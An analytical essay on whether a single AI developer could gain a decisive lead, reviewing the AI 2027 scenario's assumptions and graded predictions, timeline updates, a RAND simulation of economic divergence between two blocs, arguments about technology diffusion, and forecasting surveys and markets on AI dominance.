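AI 2027 assumes OpenBrain's head start rather than deriving it from research. In a parenthesis, it invents the company to avoid singling out a real one and imagines the others "to be 3–9 months behind". Much of the plot depends on that assumption. If a rival had an equally good model, OpenBrain would lose customers by keeping Agent-2 to itself, and the White House would have no obvious company to back.

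The real race has been closer than the one in the story. When the AI Futures Project graded the 2025 predictions, it put the lead among the top American companies at zero to two months. A reader replied that it no longer makes sense to call any company the leader, because different companies are ahead in different areas, and asked which one the project thought was in front. Epoch's scores suggest a larger gap of about twelve weeks between released models, but even that is only at the bottom of the story's range.

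A smaller lead weakens the story but doesn't refute it, because at a multiplier of 25, one month is worth about two years of ordinary software progress. But in the slowdown ending, OpenBrain loses its whole lead over DeepCent by spending a few months on a safer model, and a company only one month ahead could lose its lead through a single failed training run.

### Grading the predictions

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened and estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the story's pace. The story's fastest year begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, it would begin about 32 months after publication, in December 2027. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group calculated that AI would go from fully automating coding to superintelligence between mid-2028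 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was later, in 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

The 65% figure gives each category of prediction equal weight. If each individual prediction counts equally instead, the mean is 75% and the median 84%. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which the group considered less informative about AI's abilities. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on a widely used programming benchmark was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. The speed-up of AI research, which matters most for OpenBrain's lead, was also behind schedule.

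By August the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%. Some of the increase may come from the choice of predictions, because *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* dropped the mid-2025 benchmarks, including the one that had lagged. The update also acknowledged that China hadn't merged its AI projects as it does in the story, but said "about six months behind" was still basically right for Chinese models. It also said that OpenAI and Anthropic had not reached the level of security that OpenBrain has by mid-2026, which makes the theft more plausible.

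### From August to November 2026

The authors had meanwhile begun to forecast when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because newer models handled longer tasks than he had expected. His median moved again in August, when the three authors published these forecasts.

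| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies slow development, later dates wouldn't be evidence against the forecasts.

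Their preferred method starts from U, the number of times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. It assumes that U − 1, the extra speed, keeps doubling at a steady rate, so that

months to an automated coder = doubling time × log₂((target U − 1)/(current U − 1))

Kokotajlo's median inputs were a current U of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. The extra speed (U minus 1) then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. His overall median is earlier because he also used a fuller model and other evidence. The date depends heavily on the current U, which is hard to measure. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR considered an underestimate. In a survey that April, Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. A current U of 1.2 would move the date to May 2029, and a current U of 4 would move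 it to September 2027.

On November 10 the group sharply changed its forecasts in response to METR's assessment of Anthropic. AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which Lifland and colleagues calculated was five months ahead of the AI 2027 story. In August, the chance of so large a speedup by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They roughly mean that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Kokotajlo previously gave the superhuman researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's forecast has changed more, since in August his median for automating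 coding, an easier milestone, was 2030.

Several methods support the new dates. Extrapolating the improvement in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027, and extrapolating the share of Anthropic's work that AI can do gives late 2027. Staff reports of their own productivity give mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of the existing model that matched METR's estimate gives a median of February 2027, but this result is hard to rely on because such runs were very unlikely under the model. The methods also draw heavily on evidence from one company, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among independent forecasts would be.

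In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that the people raising the alarm belong to a small circle and that many of their premises are still disputed.

Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that work inside AI companies is messier than the tests behind these forecasts. The length of real tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* would suggest. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which hadn't published comparable figures, while the November update relied heavily on Anthropic. Naam and the update could both be right if AI is improving quickly at well-defined tasks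 and more slowly at the rest of a researcher's job. In that case, the superhuman researcher would probably arrive later than the update predicts.

The November forecasts are about the speed of AI progress and include no probability that one company will win. If three companies automate their research within a month of one another, Lifland and colleagues could still be right about 2027, even though no company resembles OpenBrain. So the evidence that brought the story's dates closer did not strengthen its premise of a single leader.

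### AI 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published another scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). It describes Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the plan "a recommendation, *not* a prediction", although they think it is plausible enough to aim for.

*AI 2040* recommends a plan, so the thirteen years between the two titles don't mean that the group's forecast moved back by thirteen years. The plan should be judged by whether the two governments could carry it out and whether the result would be better than the alternatives, not in the way the group graded *AI 2027*. It may still have been good advice even if the governments never make such a deal.

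One reader objected that the plan assumes political leaders will accept the AI safety community's view of superintelligence by 2028. He asked why it leaves out the possibility that the US government takes over the AI companies. He argued that the government has the legal powers to do this and that the companies are unpopular enough for a takeover to win votes.

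## RAND's simulation of lasting economic dominance

Most of the events in *AI 2027* happen within a single year. Sytsma looks at the twenty years after one side gets ahead and asks whether its economy would keep pulling away or the gap would shrink. He writes equations for two competing economies and runs them 4,000 times with different inputs. In about half the runs, the leading economy ends up at least a hundred times richer than its rival.

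The two economies in the simulation are countries or blocs of countries, not companies. In some runs, the leader can invest up to a tenth of its national income in extra AI hardware every year, far more than any company could invest. We therefore can't infer from the results how likely OpenAI or Anthropic is to dominate.

### The gaps between the two blocs

Sytsma tracks three main gaps between the leader and the follower. Technology is how much each unit of labour, human or AI, can produce. Deployment is how much AI labour the economy uses on top of its human labour. Hardware is the chips, data centres and power that the AI runs on. Some runs also include a gap in capital, meaning the other machines and buildings available per person.

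He measures each gap as the natural logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0 means the blocs are level, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. The income gap is then

income gap = 0.3 × capital gap + 0.7 × (technology gap + deployment gap)

where 0.3 is capital's usual share of national income. If the leader is twice as good at both technology and deployment but has the same capital per person, it is 2.6 times as rich. A richer bloc can also invest more, and once its capital has grown in proportion it is four times as rich. Half the runs let capital adjust at once and half make it adjust slowly.

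Write T, D, H and Y for the gaps in technology, deployment, hardware and income. Once the head start is over, they change each year roughly as follows:

change in T = λ × T + β × D

change in D = ρ × T − d × D

change in H = μ × Y − k × H

Here β is how much the leader learns from using AI widely, ρ is how much better technology encourages wider use, and μ is how much extra income goes into hardware. Leads in deployment and hardware fade at rates d and k, respectively. If the deployment gap is larger than the hardware gap, the leader lacks the hardware to run all the AI it wants, so its deployment gap shrinks towards its hardware gap and it learns only from the AI it actually runs.

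The most important input is λ, the rate at which the technology gap between leader and follower grows or shrinks. When λ is negative, the follower catches up by copying, and at −0.14 the gap halves every five years. When λ is positive, better technology helps the leader develop still better technology, and at 0.14 the gap doubles every five years. The gap is measured as the logarithm of the ratio between the two technology levels, so doubling the gap squares the ratio. A leader whose technology was twice as good as the follower's would have technology four times as good after five years, 16 times as good after ten and 256 times as good after fifteen.

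### Three routes to divergence

Sytsma calls a system stable if the gaps shrink back to zero after the head start ends. If they grow instead, the system is unstable and the leader has a decisive economic advantage. Because the equations are linear, whether a lead grows or fades depends only on the feedbacks, not on the size of the lead.

A positive λ is the simplest way to make the system unstable and the closest the model comes to an intelligence explosion. No values of the other parameters within Sytsma's ranges can offset it.

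The system can also be unstable when technology leaks to the follower, because wide use of AI may produce data and experience that improve the AI, which then spreads further. Suppose the technology and deployment gaps start out equal, both fade at a rate of 0.2 a year, and β and ρ are equal. If β and ρ are 0.1, the fading wins and both gaps halve every seven years. If they are 0.9, the values in one of Sytsma's illustrations, both gaps double every year until hardware runs short. The break-even point is 0.2. More generally, if f is the rate at which the technology gap fades (so f = −λ), this flywheel runs away when

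β × ρ > f × d

The remaining route goes through hardware. One might expect a shortage of chips to hold the leader back and help the follower, and at first it does. But the leader is richer, so it can buy its way out of the shortage faster. It then runs more AI, learns more and earns more. When capital adjusts quickly, this loop runs away if

β × μ > f × (k − μ)

For example, let β be 0.5, f be 0.1 and k be 0.25. If μ is 0.05, meaning an extra 5% of national income goes to AI hardware each year, the left side is 0.025 and the right side is 0.020, so the gap grows. If μ is 0.02, the left side is 0.010 and the right side is 0.023, so the gap shrinks. Worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure was about $410 billion a year in late 2025, or 0.4% of world output. The hardware route therefore requires a bloc to invest far more in AI than the world does today.

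### What happened in 4,000 runs

Sytsma gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and ran the simulation 500 times with fast capital and 500 times with slow capital for each length. During the head start, outside advantages increase the technology, deployment and hardware gaps by as much as 1 a year each. At that rate, the leader would be seven times better in each after two years. The seven-month average lag of Chinese models doesn't translate directly into one of these categories, because a six-month head start means six months of outside advantages, not that the follower is six months behind.

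The simulation drew nearly all the other inputs at random, each independently of the rest and with every value in its range equally likely. Some ranges are based on data, but Sytsma acknowledges that others are guesses. He let β and ρ run from 0 to 1 because nobody has measured anything like them for human-level AI. He let an AI worker be up to 16 times as productive as a person because it could work 168 hours a week instead of 40 and might also be four times as efficient.

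| Head start | Capital | Gap fades | Gap grows but stays below hundredfold | Hundredfold gap within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
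| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

A longer head start makes a hundredfold gap more common but hardly changes the share of runs in which the gap fades. The size of a lead cannot affect stability in a linear model, so this is not really a finding about AI. It also means the model can't be used to determine how big a lead has to be before it becomes decisive, which is one of the questions people most want answered.

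To open a hundredfold gap in twenty years from a level start, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. If both then spent a tenth of their income on hardware, the leader would spend as much in one year as the follower earned in ten. In 28% of runs the gap is growing but hasn't reached that level, and Sytsma reports that the leader in these runs is on average only about 30% richer after twenty years. His definition also counts these as decisive economic advantages because the gap would keep growing if nothing changed.

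In all, 2,024 runs reached the hundredfold gap. Technology was self-reinforcing in 1,942 of them, or 96%. Another 80 reached it through the hardware loop, and only two through the flywheel of use and learning. In his own summary of the report, Sytsma gives a median time to reach the gap of about 10 years when technology reinforces itself, with some runs taking as little as three, and about 14.5 years when it doesn't.

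Sytsma says the flywheel almost never appears because it needs a narrow range of conditions. Its inequality is easy to satisfy: calculating from his ranges, β × ρ exceeds f × d in about 86% of draws with a negative λ. But there is rarely enough spare hardware to sustain the flywheel, because growing deployment soon uses up the hardware and the slower loop through income takes over. If he is right about that bottleneck, a bloc that is good at using AI but can't expand its chip supply and power grid probably won't get far ahead by this route.

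### Why half of the runs doesn't mean a 50% chance

Sytsma draws λ evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, and technology is self-reinforcing when λ is positive. Positive values make up 0.50 of the range's 0.80 width, so about 62% of runs have self-reinforcing technology. This share follows from the range he chose, and he doesn't claim it is the probability that technology will be self-reinforcing.

His published counts are detailed enough for readers to substitute their own probability, although he does not do this himself. Of 4,000 runs, about 2,500 should have a positive λ, and 1,942 of those reached a hundredfold gap, which is 78%. Of the other 1,500 or so, 82 did, which is about 5.5%. A reader who gives self-reinforcing technology a 10% chance therefore gets

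0.10 × 0.78 + 0.90 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13

or 13%, compared with 51% in the simulation as a whole. The share of runs in which the gap fades changes a lot as well. It never fades when λ is positive, so all 844 such runs must come from the 1,500 with a negative λ.

| Chance that technology is self-reinforcing | Gap fades | Hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 51% | 13% |
| 25% | 42% | 24% |
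| 50% | 28% | 42% |
| 62.5% (Sytsma's sampling) | 21% | 51% |

This arithmetic corrects only one input, so the 78% and the 5.5% still depend on all the other ranges, including the guesses for β and ρ. Someone who thinks λ might be positive, but probably small, should use a figure well below 78%.

Forethought's 60% estimate for a large burst of AI progress is unsuitable for the table because progress could speed up in both blocs without making λ positive. If an analyst gives a sharp acceleration a 50% chance, and gives the leader a 20% chance of keeping most of the benefit to itself in that case, the probability of both is already as low as 10%.

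Sytsma checked whether other choices affected the results. Lowering the threshold from a hundredfold to a fiftyfold gap raised the share of decisive runs by about one percentage point, and cutting capital's share of income from 0.3 to 0.1 changed it by less than one point. He also varied the inputs of his illustrative cases by 20% in each direction and found almost no change in the type of outcome. These checks are useful, but they leave the ends of the range for λ fixed, and those matter far more.

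### Where the range for λ comes from

The upper end of the range comes from a short calculation:

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 = 0.53

Sytsma rounds this down to 0.5. The 1.4 is the yearly growth, in logarithms, of software efficiency that doubles every six months, an estimate he takes from Eth and Davidson. The 4 is how many times faster software might improve once AI does the research, which he chose from a range of 3 to 6. He subtracts 1 because he assumes the follower continues at the old pace. The 0.5 in the calculation is the share of software progress that matters for technology in the wider economy, and the 0.25 is the share of the speed-up that the follower fails to copy. Both are assumptions. He supports the 0.5 with estimates that better algorithms account for about half of AI progress, but he gives no evidence for the 0.25.

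The headline result could change a lot in either direction if the assumptions changed, even without new information about AI. If the follower copied all but a tenth of the speed-up, the upper end would be 0.21 and 41% of draws would be positive instead of 62%. If the speed-up were sixfold, the upper end would be 0.88 and 74% would be positive.

Another problem is that Sytsma treats the 0.53 as a multiplier. The calculation gives the amount the gap would grow each year regardless of its size, but λ is multiplied by the existing gap, so its effect grows as the leader pulls away. Suppose the leader's technology is twice as good at the start. If the gap grows by a fixed 0.1 a year, the leader's technology is about 15 times as good after twenty years. If λ is 0.1, it is about 170 times as good. With λ at 0.5, the top of the range, the ratio after ten years is an absurd 45-digit number. Using the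 0.53 this way makes hundredfold gaps more common and makes them arrive sooner.

The lower end of the range may understate how fast rivals can copy technology. At −0.30, the fastest catch-up Sytsma allows, a technology gap takes more than two years to halve. He based this limit on research finding that the results of research and development typically lose about 15% of their value a year. Individual advances in AI have spread faster. DeepSeek, for instance, nearly matched OpenAI's o1 in less than six months. If gaps could halve in six months, the range would have to extend to about −1.4, and only 26% of draws would be positive. One argument for Sytsma's slower rate is that T covers technology throughout the economy, and copying a factory takes longer than copying a training method.

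### Whether the follower can stop it

Sytsma next asks what a follower could do. He takes the runs that reached a hundredfold gap and changes some of the inputs from the moment the leader first became five times as rich as the follower.

He tests two packages of policies. "Full-stack denial" combines controls on advanced chips with restrictions on the supplies needed to build data centres. Its medium version cuts β and μ by a fifth, lowers λ by 0.04, makes hardware leads fade faster and increases the effect of hardware shortages. "Ecosystem containment" is meant to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for example through technical standards and government purchasing rules. Its medium version cuts ρ by a fifth and β by a tenth, and makes a lead in deployment fade slightly faster. The weak version of each package changes the inputs by half as much as the medium version, and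 the strong version by one and a half times as much.

| Package | Strength | Hundredfold gap avoided when technology is self-reinforcing | Hundredfold gap avoided in other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
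| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial works well against a lead that depends on hardware, but poorly against one that depends on self-reinforcing technology. In the self-reinforcing runs where strong denial fails to prevent a hundredfold gap, it delays the gap by only 1.3 years on average. Sytsma explains that the policies mostly act on deployment and hardware, while the instability comes from the technology itself.

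That explanation is correct for the policies he tested, but he also chose how strong to make them. Strong denial lowers λ by 0.06. Since λ can be as high as 0.5, this makes it negative in only about 12% of the positive draws. A package that lowered λ by 0.3 would presumably have prevented far more hundredfold gaps, but the simulation provides no evidence on whether any real policy could do that. The percentages for the other runs also come from only about 80 cases.

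Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. Early action clearly helps against self-reinforcing technology, where strong denial succeeds about a quarter of the time if the follower starts early enough. The conclusion is less convincing for the other runs, where moving from weak to strong denial at the same fivefold gap raises the success rate from 30% to 93%. Sytsma also finds that strong denial works about equally well across the earlier starting points.

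In the model, these policies also have no downside for the follower. In reality, a bloc with a fifth of its rival's income would have trouble cutting off that rival's supplies unless it controlled something the rival couldn't easily replace. It might also lose trade or provoke retaliation.

### Twenty years with the same rules

The inputs stay fixed for all twenty years of a run, which Sytsma lists as one of the model's limitations. This is particularly serious for λ, because his calculation of the upper end assumes that only the leader has AI that can do AI research. That might be true for some months, or perhaps a few years, but a typical run takes about ten years to reach a hundredfold gap.

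The same feedback can produce overwhelming dominance or a temporary lead, depending on how long it lasts. Suppose the leader's technology starts out 65% better than the follower's, λ is 0.3, and no other feedback matters. If λ never changes, the leader's technology is a hundred times better after a little over seven years. If the follower automates its own research after two years and λ drops to −0.14, the leader's technology peaks at 2.5 times as good as the follower's and is 8% better by year twenty.

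Sytsma also notes that followers may copy faster when they are further behind, since there is more to copy. If so, fewer leads would grow, and some gaps that widen forever in the model would instead be very large but finite. Limits to technology would have a similar effect. Forethought points out that a leader who reaches those limits stops growing, and others then catch up. The leader could still make its lead permanent by claiming resources nobody owns yet, above all in space, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Sytsma's model includes neither technological limits nor the claiming of unowned resources.

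The assumption that AI can replace people in every job seems to matter less. In an appendix, Sytsma assumes that AI can only partly replace people and finds that a lead can still reinforce itself, though the timing changes. While AI does only a small part of the work, extra AI adds less to output, which weakens the feedback loops that depend on deployment.

The choice of model may matter more than any single input. In *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), another simulation of the United States and China, the United States keeps a stable lead while AI assists human workers. Once AI agents produce things on their own, output depends more on how many agents a country has and how capable they are, and China may narrow the gap or even overtake the United States. Sytsma assumes from the start that AI can work on its own, yet most of his runs end with the leader further ahead.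 Running one model thousands of times can't show which of the two is more accurate.

Because Sytsma models only two blocs, he also leaves out alliances, neutral countries that trade with both sides, and any country that controls a vital part of the chip supply. He assumes that AI always does what its owners want. If a leader loses control of its AI, as in one ending of *AI 2027*, it might not control its hundredfold economy either. Ordinary accidents could matter too. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND publication, Jackson (2026) argues that a modest advantage in coping with AI failures could compound into a decisive edge. If so, caution might help a country stay ahead.

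### The economic case for diffusion

Economists have good historical reasons to expect a lead to fade. Britain lost its early monopoly on industrial machinery, and American dominance in semiconductors eroded too. In the twentieth century, Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States by adopting technologies that others had developed. Copying is usually cheaper than inventing, and followers can learn what is possible from the leader's products. According to Forethought, a chart that OpenAI published when it announced o1 made similar systems much easier to build.

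A lead can survive diffusion, though, if the leader moves fast enough. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that starts six months behind and closes a fixed fraction of the capability gap each month by copying, while also doing its own research. As a simplified example, suppose the leader's own work would widen the gap by 1 point a month and copying closes 10% of it a month. The gap then settles at about 10 points. If the leader speeds up fivefold and the follower's own research doesn't, the gap settles at about 50 points.

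A lot depends on whether copying would speed up along with everything else. Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson argued about this in the comments on Forethought's essay about one country outgrowing the world. Kokotajlo repeated his point that leaks and spying wouldn't speed up along with research. He said the same of reverse engineering, because foreign engineers would still need months to take a new product apart, and by then it would be obsolete. Davidson replied that AI that speeds up design should speed up copying just as much, because a copier does the same kind of work with extra clues.

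Davidson, it turned out, was imagining that German companies, say, could use American or Chinese AI to do the copying, while Kokotajlo was imagining that only the leader had AI that good. Davidson then estimated that in an explosion like the one in *AI 2027*, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. He agreed that a follower might well copy too slowly in that case.

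Davidson and Kokotajlo continued to disagree about what happens afterwards. Davidson thinks the software explosion will eventually run out of improvements, and everyone will then have roughly equal AI. If building robots and factories takes many more years, the followers have time to recover. Kokotajlo expects the factories to come so quickly that the leader would already have more than half of the world's useful production. They disagree about how fast machines can build more machines, and nobody has evidence from conditions close to those they describe.

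Davidson also pointed out that suppliers could demand a large share of the leading AI developer's profits. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, could refuse to work with the leader without such a share, or wait six months and deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo answered that the leader could buy the company, hire its staff or steal its data. He may be right about one company, but a leader would have to do this with many suppliers at once while their governments watched.

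The political scientist Jeffrey Ding is the best-known critic of the idea that the first country to invent a technology wins. His 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, is about general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which nearly every industry can use. Ding thinks the countries that came out ahead in past industrial revolutions were those that spread such technologies through their whole economies, not necessarily those that monopolised the newest inventions, as he explains in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* (Wang, 2025). *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), a review for the International Monetary Fund, contrasts his view with the theory that countries rise by dominating a few leading industries. Many people in the 1990s expected Japan to become the leading power. Ding's explanation for why it didn't, as summarised in the Foundation for American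 Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, is that Japan failed to make full use of its own innovations.

Ding writes mainly about how a technology spreads within a country, though people often cite him as evidence that leads erode. When a technology spreads between countries, the follower catches up and λ in Sytsma's equations is negative, whereas spread within the leading country widens the deployment gap. Ding told The Wire China that the United States is better than China at diffusing important technologies. If that holds for AI, diffusion could help preserve an American lead.

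Ding's history therefore weakens the case for a quick win by whoever first builds human-level AI, but it fits fairly well with Sytsma's slower routes, in which wide use and investment matter most. *AGI is not a milestone* likewise argues that AI of any ability will need many complementary innovations before it makes industries more productive. If so, the leader would take longer to grow richer from its better AI, and the follower would have more time to respond. A defender of Sytsma's assumptions could answer that past technologies spread slowly because people had to learn how to use them, and that AI able to do every job could do much of that work itself. The historical cases can't settle this because no earlier technology could carry out its own adoption.

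Ding's theory and Sytsma's model share the weakness of leaving out politics. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a collection of reviews, Daniel Drezner titles his contribution "An Apolitical Theory of Great-Power Transitions". In Sytsma's model, neither bloc forms an alliance or goes to war, even as one becomes a hundred times richer.

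The difference between the two kinds of diffusion also affects what to conclude from DeepSeek, which came close to the best American models in January 2025. Sytsma argues that it narrowed the gap in capability but not necessarily the gaps in deployment or infrastructure, in reply to the many people who took it as proof that leads in AI don't last. A Chinese company could match every new American model within months, but American income could still pull ahead if American businesses used AI more widely and had more chips to run it on.

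## Asking forecasters: surveys, tournaments and markets

About half of Sytsma's simulation runs end in a hundredfold gap, but that share isn't a probability. A more direct way to get one is to ask people who know about AI or have a good forecasting record. No large survey or tournament seems to have asked them whether one developer will gain a decisive strategic advantage, though several questions are closely related.

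### The closest questions

Metaculus is a website that combines volunteers' forecasts into a community prediction. One of its questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI) is *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world economy?* (2024). The community prediction was 7% in October 2024, from 32 forecasters. It was 3% in July 2025 and 5% in June 2026, by which time 78 people had taken part. With so few forecasters, these changes may only reflect who joined in. The mean in October 2024 was 14%, twice the median of 7%, because some people gave much higher numbers.

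These figures assume that AGI arrives and concern the economy, not armies or governments. A companion question, will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (2024), stood at 6% in November 2025. But a company could, like many countries, be a military power without dominating anyone.

Metaculus also asks who will develop AGI first. In June 2026 its forecasters gave Alphabet, Google's parent company, a 33% chance, Anthropic 26% and OpenAI 22%. An earlier Metaculus forecast gave Anthropic 18% and the other two almost the same chances as in June. But a developer is much more likely to be first than to dominate the economy. If only the first developer could dominate, and each would be equally likely to do so after getting there first, Alphabet's chance would be about a third of the 5%, or less than 2%.

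Metaculus doesn't seem to have a question about how far the second developer will trail the first. The closest one, *How many months ahead of the rest of the world* (2025), is about countries. Its 101 forecasters expected the United States to lead by 2.4 to 3.1 months on three measures of AI ability at the start of 2027, less than half the seven-month lag that Epoch AI found for Chinese models. Another question, *50 years after the first AGI becomes publicly known*, by the Metaculus user uganda, is about secrecy. It asks how long historians will think the AGI had been online before the public knew. The median forecast was about 1,200 hours, or seven weeks, with a one-in-four chance of more than seven months.

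In 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected 28 months to pass between a weak form of AGI and superintelligence. By Bostrom's comparison of a developer's lead with the length of the transition, a lead of two or three months is far too short for one developer to finish before the others start. The leader's systems could still be far more capable than its rivals' near the end, when progress may be fastest.

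Markets are less informative because few people trade in the relevant ones. On Manifold, where traders bet play money, *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period* is about Bostrom's singleton and pays out on "no" if several superintelligences exist without one. But a singleton might be an AI that no developer controls, and traders have little reason to care about play money in a world that has one. Another market, *Will OpenAI lose the lead in AI continually*, had four traders and gave a 61% chance that OpenAI would be out of first place for at least six months within three years. "Lead" meant first place on public leaderboards, by any margin.

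The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, ran a larger survey between April and June 2026. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report 362 responses, mostly from people in North America. Respondents used a slider to predict how many actors would be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035. 46% expected concentration and 54% expected diffusion, with only 10% choosing a position near the middle. But the most concentrated end of the slider stood for two or three actors, so nobody could predict a single winner. The result also depends on the respondents' ages, since 61% of those aged 35 to 49 expected concentration, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or over.

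The Forecasting Research Institute runs the most thorough series of surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its panel of 339 experts, known as LEAP. The institute also surveys superforecasters (people with an excellent record on short-range forecasts) and members of the public. Because LEAP surveys the same experts repeatedly, it can separate changes of mind from changes in who answers, an advantage that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) emphasises.

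LEAP's survey of November and December 2025 covered AI research and the leading companies, but its questions were about things like hiring, valuations and data centres. The survey of May and June 2026, which the institute reports in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, came closer to political power. The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. But a government that uses AI to stay in power at home doesn't necessarily dominate other countries.

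### A question about a single winner

A question that someone could actually resolve might be: "Will one AI developer dominate all its rivals on December 31, 2035?" The answer would be yes if both of these conditions held:

- Throughout 2035, no rival had an AI system, released or unreleased, as capable as the developer's best system of twelve months earlier, according to independent evaluators who tested both.
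- At least 12 of 15 judges, whom the organisers chose from at least five countries before 2030, agree that all other companies and governments acting together could not make the developer stop using its AI.

A merged company or a government project would count as one developer, to cover cases like the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. Forecasters should also give a separate probability for each condition, since a developer could be a year ahead and still have to obey a court.

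The twelve months and twelve judges are arbitrary, but forecasters would at least know what they were estimating. A worse problem is that a developer that dominated the world might be able to influence the judges. Forecasters would also wait years to learn how well they had done. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) suggests linking broad scenarios to short-term trends that people can forecast and check. For a decisive lead, forecasters could estimate whether, on a particular date, one company's best model will score at least ten points higher than any other company's on Epoch's index.

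### How the format changes the answer

People generally see a 5% risk as smaller than a 1 in 20 risk, according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023). The format of a question can also affect the number people give in response. Someone who thinks an outcome is possible but extremely unlikely may write 1% if the form asks for a percentage and 1 in a million if it asks for odds.

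The Forecasting Research Institute asked people to estimate the risk of human extinction from AI, either as a percentage or as odds of "1 in X". The estimates given as odds were about a million times lower. The odds version also showed other risks for comparison, such as 1 in 300,000 for an asteroid strike, which may account for some of the difference. Even so, a difference this large suggests that many people had no particular number in mind before the institute asked.

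The 5% estimate for economic dominance came from people answering in percentages. Regular Metaculus users have more practice with probabilities than most people, so the answer format probably affects them less, but nobody has tested this on a question about a single winner. A survey could ask each person for a number out of 100,000, also show it as a percentage, and let them revise it.

Other changes in wording also affect forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked some AI experts for the year by which an event would have a 50% chance of happening, and others for its chance of happening within a fixed number of years. The two versions are logically equivalent but produced different forecasts on every question, so the paper averaged them. By contrast, AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its own expert survey reports that three differently worded questions about extreme risks from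 AI all had a median answer of 5% or 10% in 2023. That is somewhat reassuring, though people also tend to pick round numbers like 5% and 10% when they mean a small chance.

Survey results are sometimes misreported. The institute first announced that the average LEAP expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the survey had asked what percentage of panelists would say in 2030 that the "rapid" scenario fitted best. An expert who gave rapid progress no chance could still answer 23% if they expected 23% of panelists to choose that scenario wrongly. The institute changed its wording after critics noticed the discrepancy.

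### Why small probabilities are hard to check

Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 independent events, and none of them happens. If their true rate is 1%, the probability of that result is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If 100 independent events each have a 3% chance of happening, the chance that none happens is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 0.05. If each has a 1% chance, it is about 0.37. Someone who initially found the two rates equally plausible should therefore be nearly 90% confident in the 1% rate after seeing none of the events happen. A hundred questions can provide useful evidence, but not proof.

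If no developer were dominant in 2036, we would learn almost nothing about whether 1% or 3% had been the better forecast. That outcome has a 99% chance under the first forecast and a 97% chance under the second, so someone who started out 50% confident in the 1% forecast would end up 50.5% confident. Asking the same question about 2036, 2037 and 2038 wouldn't help much, because the answers would depend on mostly the same causes.

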